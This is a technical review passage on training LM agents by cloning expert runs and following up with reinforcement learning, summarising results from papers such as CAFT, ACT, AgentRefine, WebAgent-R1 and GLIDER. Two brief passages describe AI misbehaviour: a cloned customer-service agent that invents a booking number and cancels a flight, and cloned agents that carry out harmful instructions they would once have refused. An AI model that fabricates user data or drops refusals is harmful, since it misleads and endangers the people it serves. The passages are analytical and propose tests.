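Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured drift in coding agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. On a set of ten bugs, they collected 50 runs each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two models already trained to clone its runs. They used an embedding model to turn the history at each turn into a vector, and measured how far the clones' histories were from Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Separate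 groups of Claude's own runs stayed close together.

This shows that the histories diverge, but not that the clones make more mistakes as this happens. A clone that fixes the bug in a different way also diverges from Claude's runs, though it still ends up in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

DAgger is an awkward remedy for language-model agents. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, points out that it asks the expert for one action at a time, so there is no finished run by the expert for unit tests to check. The expert also has to process the history afresh for every query. The researchers therefore let the expert take over once and finish the job:

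1. The student starts on a bug.
2. At a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30, the software replaces the student with the expert. The expert sees the student's history in its own format and isn't told that another model produced it.
3. The expert continues to the end, and unit tests check the result.
4. The student trains on the expert's part of the successful runs. Its own steps stay in the context but don't count towards the loss.

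In one example, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without success. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The student learns from recordings like this how to recover from its own mistakes.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter student on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Before the extra training, the student had already cloned 2,000 of Claude's runs.

| Extra training | Bugs fixed (%) |
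|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0 |
| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0 |
| Takeover training without the filter for repetition | 36.4 |
| Takeover training with the student's steps in the loss | 31.8 |

The model trained on the even mix fixed 15 more bugs than the model trained on the 3,000 expert runs, even though the mix contained about a third fewer runs. In early experiments, a mixture also worked better than either kind of run alone. The timing of the takeover mattered less. With smaller training sets, models trained on takeovers in turns 0–6 fixed 31.0% of bugs and models trained on takeovers in turns 16–30 fixed 32.6%, a difference of eight bugs.

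The last two rows show that a student's own steps can easily spoil the data. The filter removes runs in which the agent takes the same action three times in a row or issues at least 20 file-reading commands in succession. It removed only 3.6% of the runs, all of which had passed the unit tests, but leaving them in lowered the success rate by 3.6 points. With such runs left in, a 7-billion-parameter student's success rate on an easier set of bugs fell to 11%, from 13.3% before the extra training.

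Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can make an agent worse. Training the larger student only on its own successful runs severely reduced its performance, even after the same filtering.

The takeover runs didn't clearly stop repetition either. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failures by cause. Before the extra training, 58% of the failed runs that never submitted a fix were stuck in a loop, compared with 50% after training on the 3,000 expert runs and 54% after training on the best mixture. The student fixed more bugs, but these figures don't show that it got stuck less often than a student trained by ordinary cloning.

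### Reworded commands

A change in the environment can also put an agent in an unfamiliar situation, even if the agent has made no mistake. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this by rewording ALFWorld's commands. They updated the prompt's instructions to match, so the prompt still contained all the information the agent needed.

All three agents in the table started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Two had trained on ALFWorld demonstrations, one using the *Agent-FLAN* data described earlier and the other using AgentGym, a collection of runs from many environments. The third, AgentRefine, had not trained on ALFWorld.

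| Change to the commands | Agent-FLAN (%) | AgentGym (%) | AgentRefine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| "Clean", "heat" and "cool" take "using", not "with" | 21.6 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| "Move to" replaces "go to" | 51.4 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| "From desk 1 take mug 1" replaces "take mug 1 from desk 1" | 27.6 | 32.8 | 54.5 |
| "mug1" replaces "mug 1" | 52.2 | 38.8 | 45.5 |

When Fu and colleagues replaced "with" by "using" in three commands, the Agent-FLAN agent lost two-thirds of its successes. It had been the best agent in the original environment, but across the four wording changes it solved 38% of tasks on average, while AgentRefine solved 50%. They conclude that the two agents other than AgentRefine had memorised which command goes with which observation. When they retrained the Agent-FLAN agent without its ALFWorld data, it solved only 1.5% of the original tasks, so nearly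 all of its ability on those tasks came from the ALFWorld demonstrations.

Commands memorised from one environment can also become hallucinated actions in another. In a ScienceWorld task, the Agent-FLAN agent was told that the fork it had to find was in the bedroom. It searched the kitchen instead and tried to go to a drawer and a countertop, which are places in ALFWorld but not in ScienceWorld.

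AgentRefine trains on invented environments. GPT-4o writes a setting, a task and a set of commands based on a short description of a person, then plays both the game master and the player. The player has to make at least two mistakes and correct them after seeing the result. During training, the mistakes stay in the history but don't count towards the loss. With 8,000 training examples, counting them towards the loss lowered success on ALFWorld from 48.5% to 29.9%.

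The paper credits this practice in self-correction for the agent's resistance to rewording, but its ablation suggests that the resistance came from the commands used in training. A version trained without mistakes or corrections was about as steady, scoring 39–54% across the original and reworded commands, compared with 40–57% for the full method. Both versions had trained on many different invented commands and neither had seen ALFWorld's, so they had to rely on the commands in the prompt. The corrections did help on new tasks. Without them, success fell from 37.1% to 30.4% in the grid game BabyAI and from 21.7% to 11.7% on a set of planning games.

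A builder can reword the commands in a few test tasks to check, with little effort, whether a cloned agent's actions depend on its prompt.

### Experts who see hidden information

As the two-box example showed, demonstrations can mislead a model even when every step in them is correct. Let $z$ be a fact that the expert can see and the student can't, such as which drawer holds the knife. The student can only learn the expert's average behaviour over the values of $z$ that fit its own history $h$:

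$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\,\pi^*(a \mid h, z).$$

If the knife is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, the clone opens each with probability 0.1. That's a reasonable first guess, but it fails 90% of the time, and the demonstrations never show what to do after opening an empty drawer.

The result is worse when the student needs an action that the expert never takes. Suppose a customer-service agent has to cancel a flight, and the expert can see the customer's booking number but the student can't. Whatever the number is, the expert cancels at once and never asks for it. The student should ask, but asking has a probability of zero in every term of the sum and therefore in the average. A perfect clone invents a plausible booking number and cancels with that.

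The expert's choices look random given only the student's prompt, so the guarantee for deterministic experts doesn't apply. If the expert can't work from that prompt, the builder should at least remove steps from the demonstrations that the prompt can't justify.

Information hidden from the student is less dangerous, and can be very useful, when the expert uses it to judge the student's actions instead of to demonstrate. A reviewer who knows the booking number can tell that the student cancelled the wrong flight, and can explain that the student should have asked for the number.

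### CAFT: training on critiques of the student's own mistakes

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, built a training method on this idea. Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning, or CAFT, works as follows:

1. The student attempts each training task 16 times.
2. An expert model reviews every action. It can see information that the student can't, such as the correct sequence of actions or the product that the customer wants.
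3. If an action is wrong, the expert writes a one-sentence critique as though the student were speaking ("I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color") and gives the action that the student should have taken.
4. The wrong action stays in the training example, followed by a message that a coach has flagged it. The student trains to write the critique and then the corrected action.
5. The student also trains on its own correct actions, with a tenth of the weight.

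Once deployed, the agent has no coach and doesn't write critiques. The researchers are relying on its practice at explaining mistakes during training to help it avoid them.

They tested the method on two benchmarks. In τ²-Bench, the agent talks to simulated airline and retail customers, looks up and changes their records, and must follow a written policy. In WebShop, it has 30 actions to search an online shop and buy a product that meets every requirement. The expert was the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which solves 65.1% of the τ²-Bench tasks and 53.1% of the WebShop tasks by itself. The table gives the success rates of three smaller students.

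| Benchmark and student | Untrained (%) | Cloned expert's runs (%) | Corrected actions only (%) | CAFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 50.4 | 35.9 | 46.6 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 53.8 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 19.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 16.4 | 59.2 | 62.6 |
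| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 58.9 |

Cloning the expert's runs helped every student on τ²-Bench and harmed every student on WebShop. In the runs Zeng and colleagues inspected, the cloned WebShop agents kept searching until they ran out of actions, without buying anything. The researchers suggest that the students copied how the expert explores but not how it decides to stop. That would be a form of drift if the students searched less well than the expert and so ended up on pages where the expert had rarely been ready to buy, but the study doesn't test this.

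Cloning can also improve performance on WebShop. In the Agentic Critical Training experiments described below, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.5% to 28.0%. The collapse therefore depends on the demonstrations, the student model or the training settings, and a builder can't predict it from the expert's success rate.

CAFT beat training on corrected actions alone in all six rows, and also when the 31-billion-parameter model was the student. Its advantage averaged 8.4 points across these eight comparisons, with a large share coming from the Nemotron model's 27-point gain on WebShop. The critiques seem to matter more than the corrections, because students trained on critiques without seeing the corrected actions did better in every comparison than students trained on the corrected actions with the mistake left in the context.

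Those critiques depended on hidden information. When the researchers took it away from the expert, the three smaller students' success on τ²-Bench fell by 7.5 points on average. The hidden information also helps explain how students could outperform their expert on WebShop, since the expert doesn't have it when doing the shopping itself. To avoid teaching unfounded actions, the WebShop instructions forbid the expert to mention the target product and require it to justify each critique from what the student can see on the page.

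The same model can serve as both expert and student. When the 31-billion-parameter model was trained on critiques of its own runs, its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on τ²-Bench and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop. Someone must still supply the correct answers for the training tasks.

A second round of CAFT raised every student's score on WebShop, by 5.3 points on average. On τ²-Bench, it slightly raised the scores of the two small Gemma models but lowered the Nemotron model's score by 1.5 points and the largest model's by 4. An equal mix of CAFT data and the expert's runs gave the small Gemma models their best τ²-Bench results, 53.7% and 60.1%, while the Nemotron model did better with CAFT alone.

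In one test, the expert watched the students and replaced any action it judged wrong, so the number of corrections approximates the number of bad actions. On WebShop, the Nemotron model needed 2.7 corrections per run after CAFT, down from 6.0 before, and the other two students also improved. But with the expert's corrections, the trained students completed fewer WebShop tasks than the untrained ones, 68–75% compared with 80–81%. The researchers think CAFT removed the mistakes the expert can recognise, and that the mistakes the expert misses did more damage.

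CAFT also looked promising as preparation for reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the Nemotron model 300 updates of GRPO on τ²-Bench from three starting points: untrained, after cloning the expert's runs, and after CAFT. On unseen tasks, the CAFT version finished about five points above the other two. After about 60 updates, it had already matched the best result of the version that started untrained.

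The cloned version earned more reward than the untrained one on the training tasks but did no better on unseen tasks. One explanation the researchers give is that cloning had taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. This was one model on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that cloning is generally a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, but it is a good reason for builders to test starting points on tasks outside the training set.

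### Learning from the actions the expert didn't take

A builder can also get information about bad actions without an expert to review them. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from ordinary demonstrations. In each recorded situation, the student proposes several actions that differ from the expert's, and the environment executes them. In a flight-booking task, for example, one of these actions might enter an invalid date and produce an error message. The training needs no reward because it uses only what happened after each action.

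The researchers train on these outcomes in two ways. In "implicit world modeling", the model learns to predict the observation $o'$ that follows an alternative action $a'$ in situation $h$, by minimising

$$-\sum \log p_\theta(o' \mid h, a').$$

The student then clones the demonstrations as usual. In "self-reflection", a language model compares the outcomes and explains why the expert's action was better. The student trains to reproduce this explanation followed by the expert's action.

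Zhang and colleagues report that both methods beat plain cloning across eight environments and matched or exceeded it with half the expert data or less. Where a reward was available, reinforcement learning also reached better results when it started from models trained with these methods. However, every alternative action begins in a situation that the expert reached, so the data show what happens one step off the expert's path but not how to continue after several mistakes.

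Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Agentic Critical Training* that self-reflection still trains the model to imitate a fixed text. Their method, ACT, shows the model the expert's action and one of the model's own alternatives in random order, and the model reasons about them before picking one. It gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's action and loses 0.5 if its answer lacks the required tags. Where the environment lists admissible actions, it gets 0.1 for picking another action on the list. No one writes reasoning for the model to imitate, and the model's own reasoning isn't scored. After this stage, the model clones the demonstrations and can then go on to reinforcement learning.

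The researchers also ran the self-reflection version of Early Experience for comparison. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for ScienceWorld, which is scored out of 100. All are averages over three runs.

| Model and training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, cloning | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Early Experience | 86.4 | 79.1 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
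| Qwen3-8B, ACT then cloning | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, cloning then RL | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ACT, cloning, then RL | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, cloning | 62.6 | 57.0 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Early Experience | 42.6 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, ACT then cloning | 74.5 | 67.4 | 14.8 | 10.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, cloning then RL | 81.7 | 77.1 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
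| Olmo 3 7B, ACT, cloning, then RL | 87.1 | 83.8 | 24.1 | 21.7 |

Adding ACT raised the average in every column, though sometimes only slightly. Early Experience gave small gains in most columns but did far worse than plain cloning on ALFWorld with Olmo. The comparison used a competing team's version of one of Early Experience's two methods, so these results are a reason to test Early Experience on the model in question but don't refute it.

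Extra training time doesn't explain Qwen3-8B's large gain on ScienceWorld. When the model was trained with more cloning for that time instead of ACT, its score stayed at 22.0, versus 32.9 after ACT. On WebShop, though, the model scored 31.4% after more cloning, almost the same as the 32.0% it scored after ACT.

ACT's reward may also matter less than the comparison between better and worse answers. In the full training sequence with reinforcement learning, replacing the reward with a standard method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers lowered the results by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

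ACT assumes that the expert's action is the better one. This is often true when an untrained model proposes the alternative, but in a search for a knife, opening drawer 2 may be as sensible as opening drawer 3. If the expert could see where the knife was, the reward would favour the right drawer even though nothing in the prompt identified it. Like cloning, ACT therefore needs demonstrators that see only what the student sees.

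### Side effects outside the agent's tasks

Cloning can also damage abilities that the demonstrations don't use. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general reasoning after training it only on ALFWorld. Cloning left its score on a mathematics test roughly unchanged but lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 51.5% to 44.6%. The version that went on to reinforcement learning scored about the same as the original model on both tests. The GPQA score was 53.4% after the ACT stage alone. The cloned model's reasoning on one science question was also much longer and less focused than the ACT model's, which suggests that training on short household commands had disturbed how it reasons.

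Builders should also check whether a cloned agent still refuses harmful requests. Demonstrations of harmless tasks nearly always show the agent doing what the user asked, so cloning rewards compliance and provides few examples of declining. In the *Agent-FLAN* experiments, a similar imbalance led models to call tools when they should have answered in plain text. A cloned agent might likewise carry out a harmful instruction that the original model would have refused, particularly if the instruction resembles its usual tasks.

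The evaluations of CAFT and AgentRefine measure task performance and don't include harmful requests, so better scores don't show that the model still refuses such requests after training. A builder can test this by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after cloning, both as ordinary chat and in the agent's format with its tools available. If the model refuses less often after cloning, a natural first remedy is to add demonstrations in which the agent declines, then repeat the test.

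## What a cloned starting point does for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can correct mistakes that no demonstration covers, but an agent learns little from tasks that it always fails. The main argument for cloning first is that the agent then succeeds at some of these tasks.

### When a group of attempts is useful

In GRPO, the model attempts the same task $G$ times and earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

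$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one attempt succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

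If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Useful groups | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 20% | 83% | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |

If cloning raises an agent's success rate on a task from 1% to 20%, reinforcement learning needs about a tenth as many attempts for each useful group. Larger groups wouldn't reduce the number of attempts in the same way, because regrouping attempts doesn't produce more successes. At a 1% success rate, 128 attempts yield 1.2 useful groups on average, whether the software divides them into sixteen groups of eight or eight groups of sixteen.

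An average success rate can hide this problem. With a 20% average, most groups are useful if the model has a 20% chance on every task, but none are useful if it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest.

### How invalid actions waste attempts

Suppose a task takes ten commands, the agent has the right plan half the time, and a single malformed command ruins the attempt. If 30% of its commands are malformed, it succeeds on $0.5 \times 0.7^{10}$, or 1.4%, of attempts, and only 11% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure. If cloning cuts malformed commands to 2%, the agent succeeds on 41% of attempts, and 98% of groups contain both. The agent's planning hasn't improved, but reinforcement learning can now compare good plans with bad ones.

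The damage is smaller where a rejected command only uses up a step, as in ALFWorld. Even so, an agent with 30 steps and a 60% rejection rate has only about 12 steps to do the task.

A penalty for malformed commands can also provide a learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but one loses 0.1 for a malformed command. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty cancels out. The malformed attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, so the update is as strong as if one attempt had succeeded. The agent can then learn to write valid commands before it has completed a single task. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish useful valid commands from useless ones, and an agent can avoid it by looking around the room until time runs out.

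### WebAgent-R1: training with and without cloning

*WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most direct tests of a cloned starting point. Its agent works on private copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code repository, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. It reads the current page's HTML and writes one command, such as a click on element 7. To save memory, the software replaces earlier pages in the prompt with a placeholder but keeps all the agent's earlier actions. A rule-based check gives a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise.

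The demonstrations came from hand-written scripts that solve typical tasks on each site. The paper reports 9,460 trajectories, but its appendix groups them into 1,186 training samples, about eight per sample, so the 9,460 may be single steps rather than whole runs. Reinforcement learning used 647 other tasks and a version of GRPO, and the test set had 165 tasks. The table gives success rates for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

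| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.1 | Slightly lower |
| Cloned from the demonstrations | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| Cloned from demonstrations with long reasoning | 24.5 | 30.3 |

Without cloning first, reinforcement learning did not improve the model. Wei and colleagues think this is because the untrained model often wrote incomplete commands, such as ones missing a required argument, and so rarely earned a reward.

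That explanation fits the group calculation, although the incomplete commands weren't counted. If the model had a 6.1% chance of solving each task, about 40% of groups of eight would have been useful, which should have been enough for it to learn something. Its successes were probably concentrated in a few tasks. On the test set, it solved 13.3% of the code-repository tasks and none of the map tasks.

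The experiment also did not test some simpler remedies, such as a filter that rejects incomplete commands or a small penalty for them, which might have let the untrained model learn. The results therefore show that this training recipe needed help to get started, but not that the help had to come from demonstrations.

The effect of reinforcement learning after cloning varied by site. The success rate rose from 16.7% to 53.3% on the code repository and from 22.9% to 48.6% on the shop's management system. It stayed at 26.9% on the map and fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum. Judging by the percentages, the forum had only 19 test tasks, so successes there fell from eight to five.

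Wei and colleagues give an example of what an agent can learn from its own attempts. Suppose one task is to log out of an account and the next is to edit the account's profile. An agent trained on runs in which nobody logged out may act as if it still has access and issue commands that no longer work. If it instead trains on its own current behaviour, it reaches the login page and can learn what to do there.

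For the version with long reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter model received each demonstrated action and wrote an explanation as though it were making the decision itself. Cloning these explanations produced a better agent than the ordinary clone, but reinforcement learning then improved it by 5.8 points, compared with 13.9 for the ordinary clone. Wei and colleagues suggest that the fixed style of reasoning limited what the agent tried. The better clone did not lead to a better final agent, though the two final agents are only about six test tasks apart, which could be chance.

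The paper's highest figure, 44.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, is weaker evidence about cloning because that run started from a checkpoint released by another project, WebRL, which had used extra data generated by GPT-4.

### GLIDER: cloning before offline reinforcement learning

Hu and colleagues argue that cloning spares GLIDER's agent "brainless trial-and-error" by giving it valid sequences of actions to start from. They follow cloning with reinforcement learning because a cloned agent is limited by the quality of its demonstrations and hasn't learned to explore.

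GLIDER uses one model in two roles, with a different prompt for each. The planner reads the task and the current observation and sets a subtask, such as finding the apple juice. The controller reads the subtask and issues commands, such as "open fridge". GPT-4 divided the expert runs into subtasks, and the cloning stage trained both roles with the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta^h(g \mid d, o)\big] + \lambda n_h - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta^l(a \mid g, o)\big] + \lambda n_l.$$

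Here $d$ is the task description, $o$ the observation, $g$ the subtask and $a$ the command. The superscripts $h$ and $l$ mark the planner and the controller, whose outputs have lengths $n_h$ and $n_l$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the length penalty.

The penalty is needed because language models tend to write long sentences where the environment expects a short command. It can shorten the model's output only if $n_h$ and $n_l$ measure text the model writes. The length of a demonstrated command is a constant, so adding it to the loss would not change the training.

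The next stage is offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recorded runs instead of new attempts. A second component, the critic, estimates how much better or worse an action $u$ is than the policy's usual choice in situation $s$. This estimate is the advantage $A(s,u)$, and the policy trains on

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(A(s,u)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(u \mid s)\big],$$

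where $\beta$ is 0.99 in Hu and colleagues' experiments. This is the cloning loss with a weight on each action. An action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of about 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 gets about 0.36. No weight is negative, so the model still learns to imitate poor actions, only less strongly.

For every expert run, the data contained two runs of medium quality. Some came from partly trained clones attempting the training tasks, and others came from clones trained on a third of the tasks and tested on the rest. In one such run, the agent has to boil apple juice and discovers that the stove is broken. It tries "fix the stove", and the environment replies that no known action matches that input. Runs like this give the critic examples of actions that have no effect.

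The mix of expert and medium runs strongly affected the results. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 68.3 out of 100 with one expert run to every two medium ones, 36.0 with medium runs alone, and 29.7 with expert runs alone. The agent had scored 50.2 after cloning alone, so offline reinforcement learning on only expert runs seems to have made it worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that expert runs are too similar and cover too few situations. The critic may also have had too few bad actions to compare with the good ones.

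Hu and colleagues then removed the training stages one at a time. They also tried a single-level agent, which chose commands without setting subtasks. The table gives scores on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, where an agent gets partial credit for incomplete work.

| Llama model and design | Cloning only | Offline reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, two-level | 44.5 | 50.4 | 53.6 |
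| 3B, two-level | 48.1 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| 8B, two-level | 50.2 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| 8B, single-level | 41.9 | 50.2 | 53.9 |

Adding the cloning stage to offline reinforcement learning helped in every row. In the two-level agents, the gain rose with model size, from 3.2 points to 5.3 and then 11.2. The single-level agent gained only 3.8 points, so much of the full method's benefit depended on cloning subtasks as well as commands.

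The results in the column without cloning still depend on demonstrations. A third of the data was expert runs, clones had produced the rest, and the loss was a weighted form of cloning. The ablation therefore measures the value of a separate cloning stage, not of demonstrations as a whole.

The results also leave part of Hu and colleagues' argument untested. The paper doesn't report counts of bad actions, and it has no learning curves comparing training with and without cloning. It does show curves for further training on unfamiliar tasks, in which GLIDER starts higher and improves faster than two other reinforcement-learning methods. But these curves compare whole methods, so they can't isolate the effect of cloning on stability or sample efficiency.

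### Search agents

Cloning can also determine how an agent explores during reinforcement learning. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages. They made the training questions difficult by making specific details vague, so that "Albert Einstein" might become "a famous physicist". For cloning, they used 14,000 runs by OpenAI's o3, which averaged about 20 tool calls on a sample of their questions.

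They then ran reinforcement learning with and without the cloning stage. The table gives accuracy on three sets of research questions, with the average number of tool calls in brackets.

| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | Reinforcement learning only (%) | Cloning, then reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1.0 | 3.0 (9.7) | 10.0 (33.5) |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 10.4 | 15.8 (8.2) | 18.7 (20.4) |
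| Xbench-DS | 20.0 | 33.3 (6.8) | 35.3 (16.5) |

Cloning helped most where the untrained model was weakest. It more than tripled the final accuracy on BrowseComp but added only two points on Xbench-DS. On Xbench-DS, reinforcement learning alone also beat the 28.0% that cloning alone reached.

Without cloning, the model learned to call its tools more often, but it also repeated the same queries more. The cloned model learned to vary its queries, and its repetition fell as training went on. The uncloned model's attempts evidently included too few good changes of query for it to learn this through reinforcement learning.

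This comparison is somewhat biased towards cloning. Zhang and colleagues tested the cloned model four times on each question and kept for reinforcement learning those it answered correctly 25–75% of the time. At those success rates, at least 90% of groups of eight attempts are useful. The same questions may have been far too hard for the uncloned model, which might have learned more from easier ones.

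*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys deep research agents up to September 2025, and about half the systems it covers skip cloning. Papers on the systems that use it report steadier early training and faster progress, partly because the agent quickly learns the format of tool calls. WebSailor's developers compared training with and without cloning on complex web questions, and the model that started with supervised training ended with a much higher score. ARPO's developers added a cloning stage specifically to stop rewards collapsing early in training.

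Both using and skipping cloning can be reasonable, because the systems in these reports face different tasks. Search-R1, which skips cloning, trains on factual questions from two standard datasets. Its instructions fit in one paragraph: reason, put any search query between one pair of tags, and put the answer between another. A model that follows instructions well can do that from the start. WebSailor's questions have no obvious path to the answer and require many tool calls, so early successes are rare.

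Difficulty doesn't explain every choice about cloning, though. ASearcher trained agents for very long searches without it, and one of the starting models was QwQ-32B, a large model already trained to reason. The survey's evidence is also selective, since teams that add a cloning stage usually do so because they expect to need it.

### Agents that talk to users

Learning curves show stability better than final scores do. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments in which an agent must work with a simulated user, for example to plan a trip or guess what the user is thinking of. They cloned 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 1,000 runs from each of five environments. GPT-4o played both the agent and the user in these runs. They then trained the cloned models and uncloned ones with GRPO.

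The cloned models started with higher rewards and kept improving, while the uncloned models levelled off early at a lower reward. On some tasks, starting from a clone more than doubled the final result.

The environments use an unusual interface, which may explain part of the difference. In every task, the agent has to use one tool with up to three operations: speaking to the user, searching for information and giving an answer. Even strong commercial models did worse on two existing benchmarks after Qian and colleagues converted the benchmarks to this interface, keeping the same tasks and scoring. The demonstrations gave the cloned models practice with the interface before reinforcement learning began.

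Cloning can get an agent to succeed sometimes, but reinforcement learning can still be unstable if the reward doesn't favour the actions that led to success. Qian and colleagues report that training quickly collapsed when they rewarded each turn only for its immediate result, apparently even from a cloned start. In the guessing game, this scheme gave the agent no credit for asking a good question, which narrows down the answer but earns nothing by itself. Sharing a run's reward across all its turns worked much better.

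### WebShop: reinforcement learning beats cloning alone

In one environment, WebShop, reinforcement learning without any demonstrations produced a better agent than cloning did. Fereidouni, Mosharrof and Siddique (2024), in *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions*, trained Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter model, to buy products there. They had 1,010 human demonstrations and used PPO, an algorithm that evaluates each action against a critic's estimates instead of against a group of attempts.

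| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| Cloning | 37.05 |
| PPO, 500,000 steps | 38.55 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 42.55 |
| Cloning, then PPO for 500,000 steps | 46.95 |
| Cloning, then PPO for 1 million steps | 49.60 |

Fereidouni and colleagues were surprised that cloning alone did not beat PPO alone, but the best agents used both. In the table, 500,000 steps of PPO after cloning gave a better agent than a million steps without cloning, which is clear evidence that cloning improves sample efficiency. People had to record the demonstrations, though, so whether cloning is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of human time and computation.

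PPO probably worked without demonstrations because the set-up removed the obstacles that cloning usually removes. The software takes the list of actions $a$ that the current page allows, and the model scores each by its average log-probability per token,

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

where $h$ is the goal and observations so far. The software then picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{s(a)}$. The model therefore can't click a button that isn't on the page, and no attempt fails because of a malformed click.

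The reward also gives partial credit: it is the share of the customer's requirements that the purchase meets, reduced if the product is of the wrong type. Suppose a customer asks for two attributes, one option and a price below $140. A product of the right type with one of the attributes and an acceptable price meets two of the four requirements and earns 0.5. Two failed attempts can therefore earn different rewards, so the agent can learn from them before it makes a perfect purchase. An agent that chooses at random earns about a third of the maximum reward on average and makes a perfect purchase 6.8% of the time.

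Even in WebShop, the result depends on the learning method. Fereidouni and colleagues also list the original benchmark's results for an older agent, which used smaller language models and a simpler form of reinforcement learning. That agent succeeded 11.2% of the time with reinforcement learning alone, 29.1% with cloning alone, and 28.7% with both. With that method, demonstrations more than doubled the success rate, and adding reinforcement learning to cloning did not raise it further.

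### RAGEN: improvement and collapse without demonstrations

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to small instruction-tuned models without a cloning stage. It used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for three simple games and a 3-billion-parameter one for WebShop, and deducted 0.1 from the reward for malformed replies.

In WebShop, the agent started with high rewards and improved quickly. In Sokoban and in a bandit game, where the agent chooses between two options with uncertain rewards, performance improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the bandit agent reasoned in varied ways about the options. Later it repeated nearly the same text each time, a failure that Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap".

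The spread of rewards within a group often dropped before the average reward collapsed. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, the spread fell sharply at step 40 of a PPO run, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. The spread also shrinks when an agent succeeds nearly every time, so a low value isn't always a bad sign. In either case, the agent has little left to learn from the groups.

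Wang and colleagues responded by training only on the tasks where rewards varied most. In the Frozen Lake run, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. The same filter helped GRPO only modestly. Filtering removes uninformative tasks from the update, but only after the agent has attempted them, and it can't produce successes on tasks the agent never solves.

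The experiments show that an agent can improve without demonstrations, but not whether cloning would have prevented the collapses, because they included no cloned agent for comparison. A fair test would need several training runs from each starting point, since a single run without a collapse is weak evidence of stability.

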